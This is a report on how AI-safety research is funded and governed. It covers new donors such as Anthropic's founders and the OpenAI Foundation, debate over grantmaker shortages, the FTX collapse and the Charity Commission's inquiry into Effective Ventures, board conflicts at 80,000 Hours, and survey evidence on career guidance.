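The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is the other large new source. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society adapt to more capable AI, but has set no end date. The foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* gives a shorter-term figure of at least $1 billion over the following year, spread across medicine, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. The advertised role includes making grants for safer AI models, the part of the foundation's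 funding closest to existential risk.

The OpenAI Foundation's early awards had a different purpose. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million in a second wave. It also committed $50 million more to the same programme for 2026.

The table separates what these donors have promised from what a researcher could spend, with Longview's fund for comparison.

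| Source | Stated sum | How firm it is | What has to happen before it pays for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Personal pledges, not legally binding | They give or sell their shares and choose grants |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion at flotation | A company plan | The fund receives the shares and chooses grants |
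| Anthropic's employees | Unknown | Irrevocable once in a charity or donor-advised fund | The limits on selling end and donors recommend grants |
| OpenAI Foundation's main commitment | $25 billion | A public commitment with no end date | Staff choose grants |
| OpenAI Foundation's first community grants | $50 million | Awarded | Nothing, but the money is for community groups |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | $20 million by September 2025 | In the fund | Grantmakers had already paid out $11.1 million |

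Much of the new money will go to other causes. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the money was a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has found investors to expand its supply of the mobile phones recipients need to get payments. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees and expects considerable new support for animal advocacy.

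Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, calculated in a widely read estimate that leading American AI companies have created at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects donors from AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors did, but notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

An adviser may turn away a willing donor. To protect its independence, Longview refuses donations from advanced AI companies, their founders, their board members and any foundations these people control. As written, the rule covers Anthropic's co-founders but does not mention its other employees.

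Organisations that start hiring before the money arrives take a risk. Some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects when the FTX Future Fund was giving generously, but FTX collapsed within months and the funding ended. Anthropic has a real business, unlike FTX, which was a fraud, but a new group that depends on a pledge could still run out of money if the share price fell or the donor changed their mind.

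### Are there too few grantmakers?

According to lukeprog, Coefficient Giving does not give more mainly because it has too few staff. Locked shares cannot be the reason, since it has had money to spend for years. A new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually stays unspent for another year.

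The $30 million is well above the average of more than $10 million a year that Coefficient Giving reports for its current grantmakers. The higher figure may reflect a growing budget, but it comes from a post meant to attract applicants.

The best evidence for the claim comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which tripled its staff in about a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and Hazell reports that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had been running out of good projects, the extra grants should have looked worse. But the grantmakers were judging their own recent grants, most of which had not had time to succeed or fail.

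The sum a grantmaker moves also overstates what the grantmaker adds. If a grant made a year late does 20% less good, a new employee who gets $30 million out a year earlier adds the same benefit as $6 million in timely grants, because the rest would have come anyway. The employee adds more if the delay would have lasted several years, if a project would have closed while it waited, or if progress in AI would have made late grants nearly useless. People who expect powerful AI within a few years therefore consider the shortage far more serious than others do.

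Scott Alexander questioned whether the money needed to wait. He named five groups that he thought could each usefully spend another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. If they were good and short of money, he saw no need for a larger staff to find them. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year.

lukeprog declined to discuss particular groups, but explained that an organisation could put more money to good use and still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for a grant. Some apparent gaps may also be out of date because the group has just received a large grant that nobody has announced. Most of the time of the people hired in the new round, on lukeprog's team at least, would go into planning and finding founders for new projects. This narrows the disagreement considerably. The money for well-known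 groups waits partly because Coefficient Giving thinks it can find something better, and additional staff are supposed to find it.

Marcus Abramovitch extended earlier estimates to get about 1,400 full-time workers in AI safety, and put the number of full-time grantmakers at about 50. That is 28 workers for each grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten people. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, and he expected renewals for established groups to take little time. He therefore thought the existing grantmakers should be able to handle the workload.

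A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low. If the true number were 2,800, there would be 56 workers for each grantmaker. But cb's main objection was that the ratio counts people who already have jobs and leaves out those who could start useful work if someone found and funded them. Finding these people is one of the team's priorities. Renewals can also involve real work. One of cb's colleagues had worked closely with the group Heron AI Security on a list of urgent security problems and on new programmes to address them.

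Abramovitch was not persuaded. He argued that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. In his view, having more money than good projects could equally mean that talented grantmakers should leave to start projects. Another commenter thought 28 was low compared with fields such as space technology, where funders read 75-page technical applications. The commenter also asked whether AI safety funders used part-time outside reviewers, as other fields do.

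Aaron Scher set out four situations a funder might be in, and what each would imply for hiring:

| | Plenty of money | Little money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong applicants | Lower the standard; hire mainly to avoid harmful grants and handle the volume | Some grantmakers are important for choosing among them, but the field may not need many |
| Few strong applicants | Unclear: recruit founders, or stop hiring and do the work directly | Raise money or do the work directly |

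Scher thought that AI safety was closest to having plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, the value of another grantmaker depends mostly on whether active grantmaking works, and he wanted more evidence on that. A commenter, Jay K, thought the field might instead have many strong applicants, but warned that lowering the standard has its own drawbacks. Legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, whatever their size, and original donors often restrict what their money can support.

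Counting workers can't settle this dispute, because both sides could accept a count of 28 and still disagree about what a new grantmaker would do. A funder could provide better evidence by publishing the outcome of every project it helped launch, including those that closed, and the staff time each took. Until then, the case for hiring is strongest where there is a visible backlog of unread proposals.

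If a grantmaker really moves $30 million, it is hard to see why Coefficient Giving ever leaves a grantmaking job unfilled. Robi Rahman asked why it did not hire the runner-up. lukeprog replied that it sometimes did, but that it kept to its hiring standard partly because managers had little time. Another commenter doubted that this justified leaving millions in an account for a year.

Peter Slattery proposed that Coefficient Giving find good grantmakers by letting many people make very small grants or work part-time, then giving larger budgets to those whose results were good. Applicants would face a less demanding test at the start, and the funder would learn more from their real decisions than from an interview. Regranting on Manifund already provides some evidence of this kind. However, results take years to appear, and the funders want more grantmakers now.

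### Paying for results

Another proposal is to offer prizes, which would reduce the need for grantmakers. In ordinary grantmaking, someone has to judge each team before it starts. With a prize, the funder describes a result and promises a sum to whoever achieves it. Nobody has to investigate the teams in advance, and teams the funder has never heard of can compete.

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million before one won in 2004. A prize can also expire unclaimed, as the Google Lunar XPRIZE did.

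In an advance market commitment, donors promise to buy a product, or to add to its price, if a company makes one that meets a set standard. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, and by 2024 the programme had immunised more than 225 million children. In AI safety, donors could make a similar promise for secure computing equipment or tools for auditing models. Smaller bounties of perhaps $50,000 to $500,000 could pay for narrower results, such as repeating the central experiment of an important paper.

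These methods suit problems where everyone can recognise success, such as getting a spacecraft into space. It is much harder to write a test that shows an AI system will pursue the goals people intend, and a badly chosen test would reward teams that pass it without making anything safer. Experts would have to write the rules and judge the entries, so some staff time would move from choosing teams to defining success. Competitors also have to pay their own costs until they win. Ruth would have needed savings or an investor to spend six months on an untested idea in the hope of a prize.

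### Why some donations do more than others

Two donors who give the same sum to AI safety can achieve very different amounts, because the law and their own circumstances limit what each can support. In the United States, donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, from their taxable income. These charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purposes, but its donors get no charitable deduction. The rules are tighter for private foundations such as Good Ventures, which cannot pay for election campaigns and face severe restrictions on supporting lobbying.

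If the deduction saves Maya 35 cents on the dollar, a gift of $100,000 to Ruth's group costs her $65,000, while the same gift to a lobbying organisation costs the full $100,000. Lobbying is the better choice only if each dollar does at least 1.54 times as much good there (100 ÷ 65). That may well be true if foundations have already paid for most of the research they like and cannot pay for the lobbying. Once Maya puts money into a donor-advised fund, she can no longer use it for an election campaign, so she would need to decide before claiming the deduction.

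The total that donors can give a candidate depends more on how many of them there are than on how wealthy they are. Federal law lets one person give a candidate $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so a billionaire acting alone can give the campaign only $7,000, while a hundred donors can give up to $700,000.

A donor's nationality and business connections matter too. Some think tanks outside the United States do not want to appear influenced by an American funder, so a European donor may be able to support work that Good Ventures cannot. An organisation that tests OpenAI's models may refuse money from the OpenAI Foundation to protect its independence. Other groups want several funders so that they can survive if one leaves.

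Longview looks for gaps of this kind and argues that an extra donation to fill one can be several times more valuable than more money from existing donors. Coefficient Giving has similarly estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last dollar Good Ventures gives to AI safety. Both organisations want to attract donors, and both estimates rest on their own judgement of what grants achieve. Whatever the exact multiple, a donor who can legally and credibly support work that the largest funder cannot will often do more good there than by adding to grants it would make anyway.

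## Who pays for these organisations, and who oversees them?

These intermediaries give career and donor advice for free, so they rely on outside funding. Several of the best-known ones get much of it from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Many of the people who oversee these intermediaries also work, or used to work, for another of them.

### Where the operating money comes from

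Good Ventures provided roughly four-fifths of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, based on figures in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS that in the early years the team was mostly growing large enough to give away her and Moskovitz's fortune. It gained capacity to work with other donors as the couple approached their target rate of giving.

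Part of the money runs other intermediaries. These are some of the largest operating grants on record:

| Recipient | Purpose and period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | General support and marketing, 13 grants up to early 2025 | $39.4 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | General support, June 2023 to May 2024 | $37.5 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Operating costs, up to October 2024 | $19.2 million |
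| Effective Ventures | General support, December 2022 | $11.4 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Costs of becoming independent, May 2024 | $1.45 million |

The grants total about $109 million. The largest was $23.2 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, listed in Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, May 2024)*. Open Philanthropy earmarked $10.6 million of its grants to 80,000 Hours for marketing. Longview first received four grants worth about $4 million, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $15.2 million in October 2024.

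80,000 Hours had received about £45 million from all its donors by January 2026, according to its *Our donors* page. The 13 grants from Coefficient Giving are worth roughly £30 million, or two-thirds of that, and it has given more since. No other donor has given more than £2 million. The smaller donors include Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and 80,000 Hours staff, who have given up part of their salaries.

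The Long-Term Future Fund gets the money it grants from many donors, which makes it look more independent, but it belongs to EA Funds. EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism on 1 July 2025, and the centre agreed to cover a deficit of about £141,000 in EA Funds' operating budget. Through its funding of the centre, Coefficient Giving therefore helps keep open a fund that researchers might approach after Coefficient Giving has turned them down.

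With a single large donor, staff spend less time raising money and can plan further ahead if they trust the donor. Effective Ventures, the charity that used to house several of these organisations, listed the loss of Open Philanthropy's support among its main risks, but expected "ample warning" before any cut.

The public may learn less as a result. 80,000 Hours was not raising money when it prepared its review of 2023 to mid-2025, and it explains there that staff first considered not publishing one. They settled on a short version, and warned that its brevity made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. An organisation that needed thousands of small donations would have had a stronger reason to explain its problems in public.

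### One charity for many organisations

Effective Ventures began as the Centre for Effective Altruism, an umbrella organisation that MacAskill and the other founders set up for their first two projects. By 2022 it included the centre, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds, Longview and others. Each had its own director and staff, but legally they were all part of one British charity, which was closely linked to another in the United States.

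This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, spares a new project the work of registering a charity, running a payroll and preparing accounts. The umbrella organisation keeps each project's donations in a separate fund and charges the project for shared services. But one board is legally responsible for all the projects, so a scandal involving the board affects every one of them.

Sam Bankman-Fried began supporting the group long before his exchange existed. He gave 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and his trading company, Alameda Research, gave it between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, hoping to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Two of Effective Ventures' five British trustees worked with the foundation, Nick Beckstead as its chief executive and MacAskill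 as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Researchers who had counted on those grants lost their expected income. Those who had already received money worried that they might have to return it, because the people winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover past payments for its creditors.

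Effective Ventures held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. Its trustees set the money aside and, on 19 November, reported the matter to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They also excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about FTX's bankruptcy.

The charity later took legal advice and agreed to return $4.2 million to the FTX estate. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* puts FTX's donations at $26.8 million. The difference is probably money that went to the American sister charity, which the Commission does not regulate.

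Open Philanthropy soon became even more important to the group. In December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy, it recommended the $11.4 million in general support for Effective Ventures, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support*.

### What the regulator found

The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022, which gave its investigators legal powers to demand documents from the trustees and others. Effective Ventures told supporters in *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* that the Commission's interest made sense, given the size of the FTX collapse.

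The Charity Commission examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had managed conflicts of interest. On the first question, its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concludes that the trustees acted quickly and diligently after FTX collapsed and met their legal duties. The Commission took no part in the settlement with the FTX estate.

It was more critical of how the charity had been run before FTX's bankruptcy. Two trustees also had roles at FTX's charities, so it was sometimes unclear whom they were acting for. The charity's governing document contained rules on conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise a conflict or told them how to report one. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy. The charity also had no dedicated finance team until that year, and it had not consistently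 followed its own financial procedures as its income grew.

The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, or that anyone had failed to manage a conflict of interest over FTX's donations. Weak rules had put the charity at risk but, as far as the investigators could tell, had not led to an improper decision. Both trustees with FTX connections resigned during the inquiry. The charity also reported a safeguarding incident involving another trustee, which happened before that person joined the board. The Commission found no wider pattern and advised the charity on how to improve its procedures.

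When the report came out in May 2024, Amy Spiller, the Charity Commission's head of investigations, said the charity was "on a surer footing for the future". That is a reasonable verdict on the questions the Commission asked. But the Commission did not examine whether Effective Ventures, even while complying with the law, had shown seriously poor judgement by not questioning Bankman-Fried's business earlier or by relying on two very large donors.

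Effective Ventures has since tightened its rules. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), its legal team keeps a register of trustees' conflicts of interest, and every board meeting begins with a request to disclose new ones. New trustees sign a declaration of interests and receive training. A written scheme sets out which decisions the board makes and which project leaders make.

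The most expensive mistake in those accounts, unrelated to FTX, was buying Wytham Abbey, a large historic house near Oxford, in April 2022 as a place for conferences and research meetings. The charity closed the project two years later and tried to sell the house for what it had paid. Property experts advised a much lower price, and the charity sold it for £6 million in November 2025, after writing £8.6 million off its value. That loss is about two and a half times what the British charity returned to the FTX estate. The figure is public because British charities of this size have to publish audited accounts.

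### How the organisations separated

The crisis took managers away from the projects. Howie Lempel, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, became interim chief executive of Effective Ventures' British charity, and Brenton Mayer ran 80,000 Hours in the meantime. Lempel decided in October 2023 not to return, and Niel Bowerman took over permanently in January 2024. 80,000 Hours' staff later wrote that the long interim period had made it harder to form ambitious plans.

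In November 2023, Effective Ventures' trustees decided that all its projects should become independent. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, left in November 2024. Forethought, which studies how society should handle a rapid transition to advanced AI, left in February 2025. 80,000 Hours followed at the end of March, and Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers, left in April.

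The Centre for Effective Altruism was still part of Effective Ventures in June 2025, and the charity's trustees were discussing Longview's departure during that financial year. The trustees do not intend to take on new projects and expect to close the charity in 2026 or later. The charity's average number of employees fell from 109 to 68 in a year.

Separation adds costs because each organisation now needs its own board, accounts, insurance and lawyers. Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $460,000 in Britain and $990,000 in the United States solely to cover the costs of separating.

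The change means that trouble at one organisation no longer automatically becomes a legal problem for the others. 80,000 Hours expected it to bring more legal, financial and reputational independence. It did gain legal independence, and it no longer depends financially on Effective Ventures, but it still depends on the donor that supported Effective Ventures.

### Who sits on 80,000 Hours' boards

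80,000 Hours now consists of two British bodies. A nonprofit company, 80,000 Hours Limited, runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service. A registered charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. Anna Weldon sits on both boards.

All five of the company's original directors remain on its board, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. The Charity Commission's register entry, *80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION*, lists the charity's three trustees.

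| Person | Board | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Abele | Company | Former chief executive of METR |
| Alex Lawsen | Company | Grantmaker at Coefficient Giving; former manager at 80,000 Hours |
| Josh Rosenberg | Company | Chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute; formerly at GiveWell |
| Konstantin Sietzy | Company | Deputy director at Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Anna Weldon | Both | Chief of staff at GiveWell; formerly at Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism |
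| Katie Hearsum | Charity (chair) | President of Longview Philanthropy |
| Susan Shi | Charity | Effective Ventures' general counsel when 80,000 Hours left, and due to move to the Centre for Effective Altruism |

These people know the field well. Lawsen has managed the advice service, and Hearsum runs operations at an organisation of similar size. Someone with no knowledge of AI safety would need months to learn which of 80,000 Hours' decisions matter.

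But all three of the charity's trustees have worked for organisations whose running costs Coefficient Giving partly pays, and Weldon has also worked for Coefficient Giving. Lawsen, who sits on the company's board, works for Coefficient Giving, its main funder. As a director, Lawsen can learn about 80,000 Hours' finances and plans, which would be useful to colleagues who decide on its next grant. The role also requires Lawsen to put 80,000 Hours' interests first, even when Coefficient Giving would prefer something else.

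If 80,000 Hours' staff wanted to publish an article arguing that Coefficient Giving was spending its AI money badly, Lawsen would have an obvious conflict and could stay out of the discussion. The three trustees would have no personal stake in the article, so an ordinary conflict rule might not apply to them. But Hearsum's employer relies on the same donor, as did the organisations that employed Weldon and Shi when they joined the board, so they might be cautious even if nobody asked them to be.

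There is no public evidence that the overlaps have changed a decision at 80,000 Hours. Having two boards also limits some of the overlaps. Hearsum, for instance, does not sit on the board of the company that runs the job board and the headhunting service, both of which could help Longview recruit.

Coefficient Giving's donors are more closely involved in its own governance. The staff who investigate grants work for a company, Coefficient Giving LLC, and most of the researchers work for a separate nonprofit. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, each has a board of four. Tuna and Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of the money, sit on both boards, and Tuna chairs them. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, also sits on both. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, has the fourth seat at the company, and Rakesh Mehta has the fourth at the nonprofit.

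### Rules on conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each person who investigates grants to keep a list of close ties to people they might fund and update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that overlap with the person's grants.

The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict. It may require the grantmaker to tell the people approving the grant about the conflict, or ask an independent colleague to review the proposal. If the conflict is serious, the grantmaker must withdraw from the investigation. Staff must also report any gift worth more than $50, and hiding a conflict can count against them at work.

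The policy discourages staff from joining the boards of organisations that Coefficient Giving funds and suggests that they attend as observers instead, but it allows board membership under certain conditions. Lawsen's seat at 80,000 Hours is one of the exceptions. Lawsen makes grants in AI governance, and 80,000 Hours has received its money from the programme for capacity building (work meant to increase the number and skill of people in a field), so the two jobs are at least partly separate.

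Berger gives another example in the letter about 2025, praising MATS, which Coefficient Giving funds. A footnote mentions that Berger's wife had joined MATS's staff that December. Readers can take the connection into account, but Berger does not say who now approves MATS's grants.

Open Philanthropy used to publish relationships like this with its grants. It generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old entries from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. The concern is fair, since a romantic relationship or a friendship involves someone who never agreed to publicity. But without these disclosures, outsiders who read the rules cannot check how often anyone withdraws from a decision.

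GiveWell still publishes many of its connections. Its *Relationship Disclosures*, for example, names three current staff members who once worked for IDinsight, a research organisation that has received grants on GiveWell's recommendation. A funder could publish past employment but keep romantic relationships confidential, since they are more private. It could also report, without naming anyone, how many grants in a year involved a declared conflict and how many investigators stepped aside.

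The Long-Term Future Fund took a different approach in a draft policy, *Request for Feedback*. Its managers expected to make a significant fraction of their grants to people or organisations they already knew. If every such tie barred a manager from voting, few well-informed managers would be left to vote. They proposed to let relatively few conflicts block a grant, and to disclose the relevant ones openly when recommending it. Readers could then discount a manager's enthusiasm for a friend. However, learning that a manager had approved a friend's grant would do little to help a rival applicant who was rejected.

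80,000 Hours applies the same principle to its articles. Its guide to grantmaking careers opens by disclosing that 80,000 Hours and the writer have ties to Coefficient Giving. This is useful because the guide encourages people to take jobs that Coefficient Giving is struggling to fill.

### Whom they answer to

The largest donor has the most direct power over these organisations. Good Ventures has already stopped supporting some subjects that Coefficient Giving's staff wanted to fund, and the staff had to accept the decision. Longview Philanthropy says it does not let donors direct its investigations or choose the risks it works on. This policy protects individual recommendations, but it cannot stop a funder from deciding not to renew an operating grant to Longview.

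Trustees have a legal duty to act only in their charity's interests, and they can dismiss a chief executive or refuse a donation. Regulators step in when trustees may have neglected that duty. The Charity Commission investigated how Effective Ventures handled FTX's money, but it would not normally ask whether 80,000 Hours should prioritise AI over nuclear war, or whether its advice works.

Users have the least formal power. They pay nothing, so an organisation loses no money when they leave, and they do not elect its board. Effective Ventures' projects regularly surveyed users for their opinions. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI, critics such as Rocky argued against the change on the Effective Altruism Forum and received a considered reply, but the staff did not need their consent. Ratings and complaints matter mainly when staff or a donor choose to act on them.

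Limiting a donor's share of the budget reduces its power. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have capped their contribution to GiveWell's operating expenses at 20%. The boards still overlap, since Tuna is a director of GiveWell and Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, helps to govern Coefficient Giving. But GiveWell could lose this support and keep most of its staff.

The same cap would be hard for 80,000 Hours to meet. It cost $10.4 million to run in 2024, so Coefficient Giving could have paid about $2.1 million, leaving $8.3 million for other donors. Those donors have given at most about £15 million in total since 2011, or roughly £1 million a year. They would have had to give about six times as much as usual, or 80,000 Hours would have had to shrink drastically. A cap that changed gradually over several years would be more realistic. New donors from AI companies might fill the gap,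 though their money would also raise questions about independence.

In the letter, Berger also warns that ambitious funders often assume they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors. He wants Coefficient Giving's staff to take more responsibility for whole problems while still respecting what grantees know. An organisation with only one funder depends on its grantmaker being as open to disagreement as Berger would like, because it can't ignore bad advice the way an organisation with several funders can.

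Adding outsiders to a board would be much easier than replacing a donor. In its report, the Commission warns other charities that conflicts are more likely when a board is small, when trustees are closely related, or when the charity deals with organisations in which trustees have interests. The 80,000 Hours Foundation has only three trustees. If one steps aside from a decision, the other two must make it, and both may know the organisation concerned. The foundation could add two or three trustees who have experience in charity finance, journalism or university careers services and have never worked for an organisation that relies on Coefficient Giving. That would leave enough people to decide. The new trustees would need time to learn the field, but they could question what people in it take for granted.

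## Does the career guidance change what people do?

Many people who work on existential risk say that career advice, university groups, courses or conferences helped them get into the field, and employers can name people they hired through 80,000 Hours. But nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of these people would have found similar work anyway. The question matters to donors because Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking capacity for AI, according to Asya, a team member who posts under that name.

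### The multiplier argument

The case for spending so much on recruitment starts with what supporters call the multiplier effect. Asya points out that someone who takes a short time away from direct work, such as research or policy, to persuade an equally talented friend to spend the rest of their career on it would nearly double the good they do over a lifetime.

The effect of helping someone into the field depends on how likely they are to join, how long they would stay and whether they would have joined anyway. Suppose Ruth, a researcher, takes a year off research to train Daniel, an engineer as able as she is. There is a 50% chance that he joins the field, where he would work for 20 years. If he does join, there is a 60% chance that he would have done so without her. Ruth's year of training him then adds, on average, 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4 years of work in exchange for one year of her own,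 so it is worthwhile.

Changing one assumption can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Calculation | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 | 4 |
| Daniel has only 5 useful years | 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 | 1 |
| Ruth has a 10% chance of success | 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 | 0.8 |
| Daniel's job would have gone to someone 80% as good | 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
| There is a 95% chance that Daniel would have joined anyway | 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 | 0.5 |
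| Daniel would certainly have joined, but a year later | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |

The calculation for Daniel's job assumes that the person he displaces does nothing else useful. If that person finds another post in the field, most of the four years are not lost.

80,000 Hours' staff think AGI may well arrive between 2030 and 2035. That belief makes the work urgent, but it also shrinks the multiplier, because a new recruit may have five years to contribute instead of 20 if most of the important work has to happen before AGI arrives.

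Teaching many people at once can make up for a low chance of changing any one person's career. If Ruth instead taught a class of 30, where each student had a 5% chance of joining the field and 80% of those who joined would have done so anyway, she would add an average of 30 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 6 years of work. Only one or two students would join, and about one class in four would produce someone who joined because of her. A programme can be well worth running even if it changes very few careers, but such a small effect is hard to detect.

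Ruth could eventually count how many students took jobs in the field and how long they stayed, but she could never observe what the same students would have done without her class. The difference between these two outcomes is her counterfactual effect, which everyone who evaluates career guidance has to estimate.

### What people in the field remember

The simplest method is to ask people what influenced them. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people who were doing or considering longtermist work to take a survey, and 217 answered. They each received $200 and probably spent about three hours answering the questions.

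Open Philanthropy sent survey invitations to people who already looked successful. It asked advisers in each field to recommend people with especially promising careers. As a guide, advisers were supposed to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see that person barred from the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy asked about in the survey.

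Staff and advisers then gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career. One person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two people with weights of 100. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher. Open Philanthropy kept the weights secret, which spared respondents a public ranking but stops outsiders from checking how far the results depend on a few people's opinions. Weighting changed some results, such as moving OpenAI much higher in the ranking, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

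Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists the influences that did well on every measure the staff used: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before the survey, the staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than 100 times as influential as the rest. On the main measure, the highest of the 34 listed influences scored about 40 times as high as the lowest. The scores don't account for what each influence cost.

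The way the staff asked the question also changed the answers. Open Philanthropy ranked 13th or 15th when respondents described their influences in their own words, but first or second when they chose from a list that included it. Open Philanthropy suggests mostly ignoring its own ranking, because it could see who had given each answer and respondents may have credited it for programmes it funded. In about a fifth of a sample of 50 responses, people had named a programme among the most important influences on their lives, then left it out and picked a different one when they chose from the list.

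About half of the influences people named in their own words had no clear link to effective altruism. Some credited a supportive family or a naturally open mind. A career adviser may be one cause among many, and people who have retold their career story many times may no longer know which cause mattered most.

Rose acknowledges that the survey mainly collected success stories. If a conference drew ten people into the field and put off twenty others, only the ten could later have received an invitation to the survey. Most of the influences respondents reported dated from 2015 to 2018, before much of the growth in AI safety programmes.

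Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list, and Asya reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
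| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

Naming a programme among one's four main influences is stronger evidence of its effect than having attended it, and 60% is a large enough share to suggest that the programmes probably have some effect. But the funder again chose the respondents, partly to evaluate its own grants, and it supported so many of the field's entry points that most newcomers would have encountered at least one. The survey is also weak evidence about current spending, because MATS and BlueDot, which ran the online course, are now among the team's biggest grantees but were too new in 2023 to have influenced many established people.

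The 2024 EA Survey, which did not require an invitation, reached a wider group. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the number of respondents as roughly 1,850. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents named the organisation as important for getting involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. Asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named 80,000 Hours, second to personal connections.

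Respondents could choose several answers to each question, and some had found the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding those people lowers the figure from 59% to 53%, so this bias explains only a small part of the result. A more important limit is that people can join the movement, read its articles and give to its charities without changing jobs.

80,000 Hours' own 2022 user survey had a more serious problem, because the organisation had emailed it to people whose successes it had already recorded, and team leaders had written personally to people they had helped. When asked which resource connected with effective altruism was the most influential, 61% of those who answered chose 80,000 Hours. The survey also went to applicants 80,000 Hours had turned down for advice. Staff could have compared the two groups' careers, but the summary they prepared for the Centre for Effective Altruism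 contains no such comparison.

### Placements and advertising

It is easier to verify that someone took a job than that advice influenced them. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours' headhunters carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements on which they believed their work had some counterfactual effect, or about one for every 20 searches. Even at five hours per search, each placement would have taken roughly 100 hours, not counting the time spent building the database. If only a few of those people did years of work that nobody else would have done, the searches took little time relative to their benefit.

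80,000 Hours staff explain how they judged 15 of the cases, all from 2025. In each, the employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it had not been considering. The staff concluded that these jobs would probably have stayed empty. This is strong evidence that the employer would otherwise have missed that person, but weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty, because the employer might have hired its second choice.

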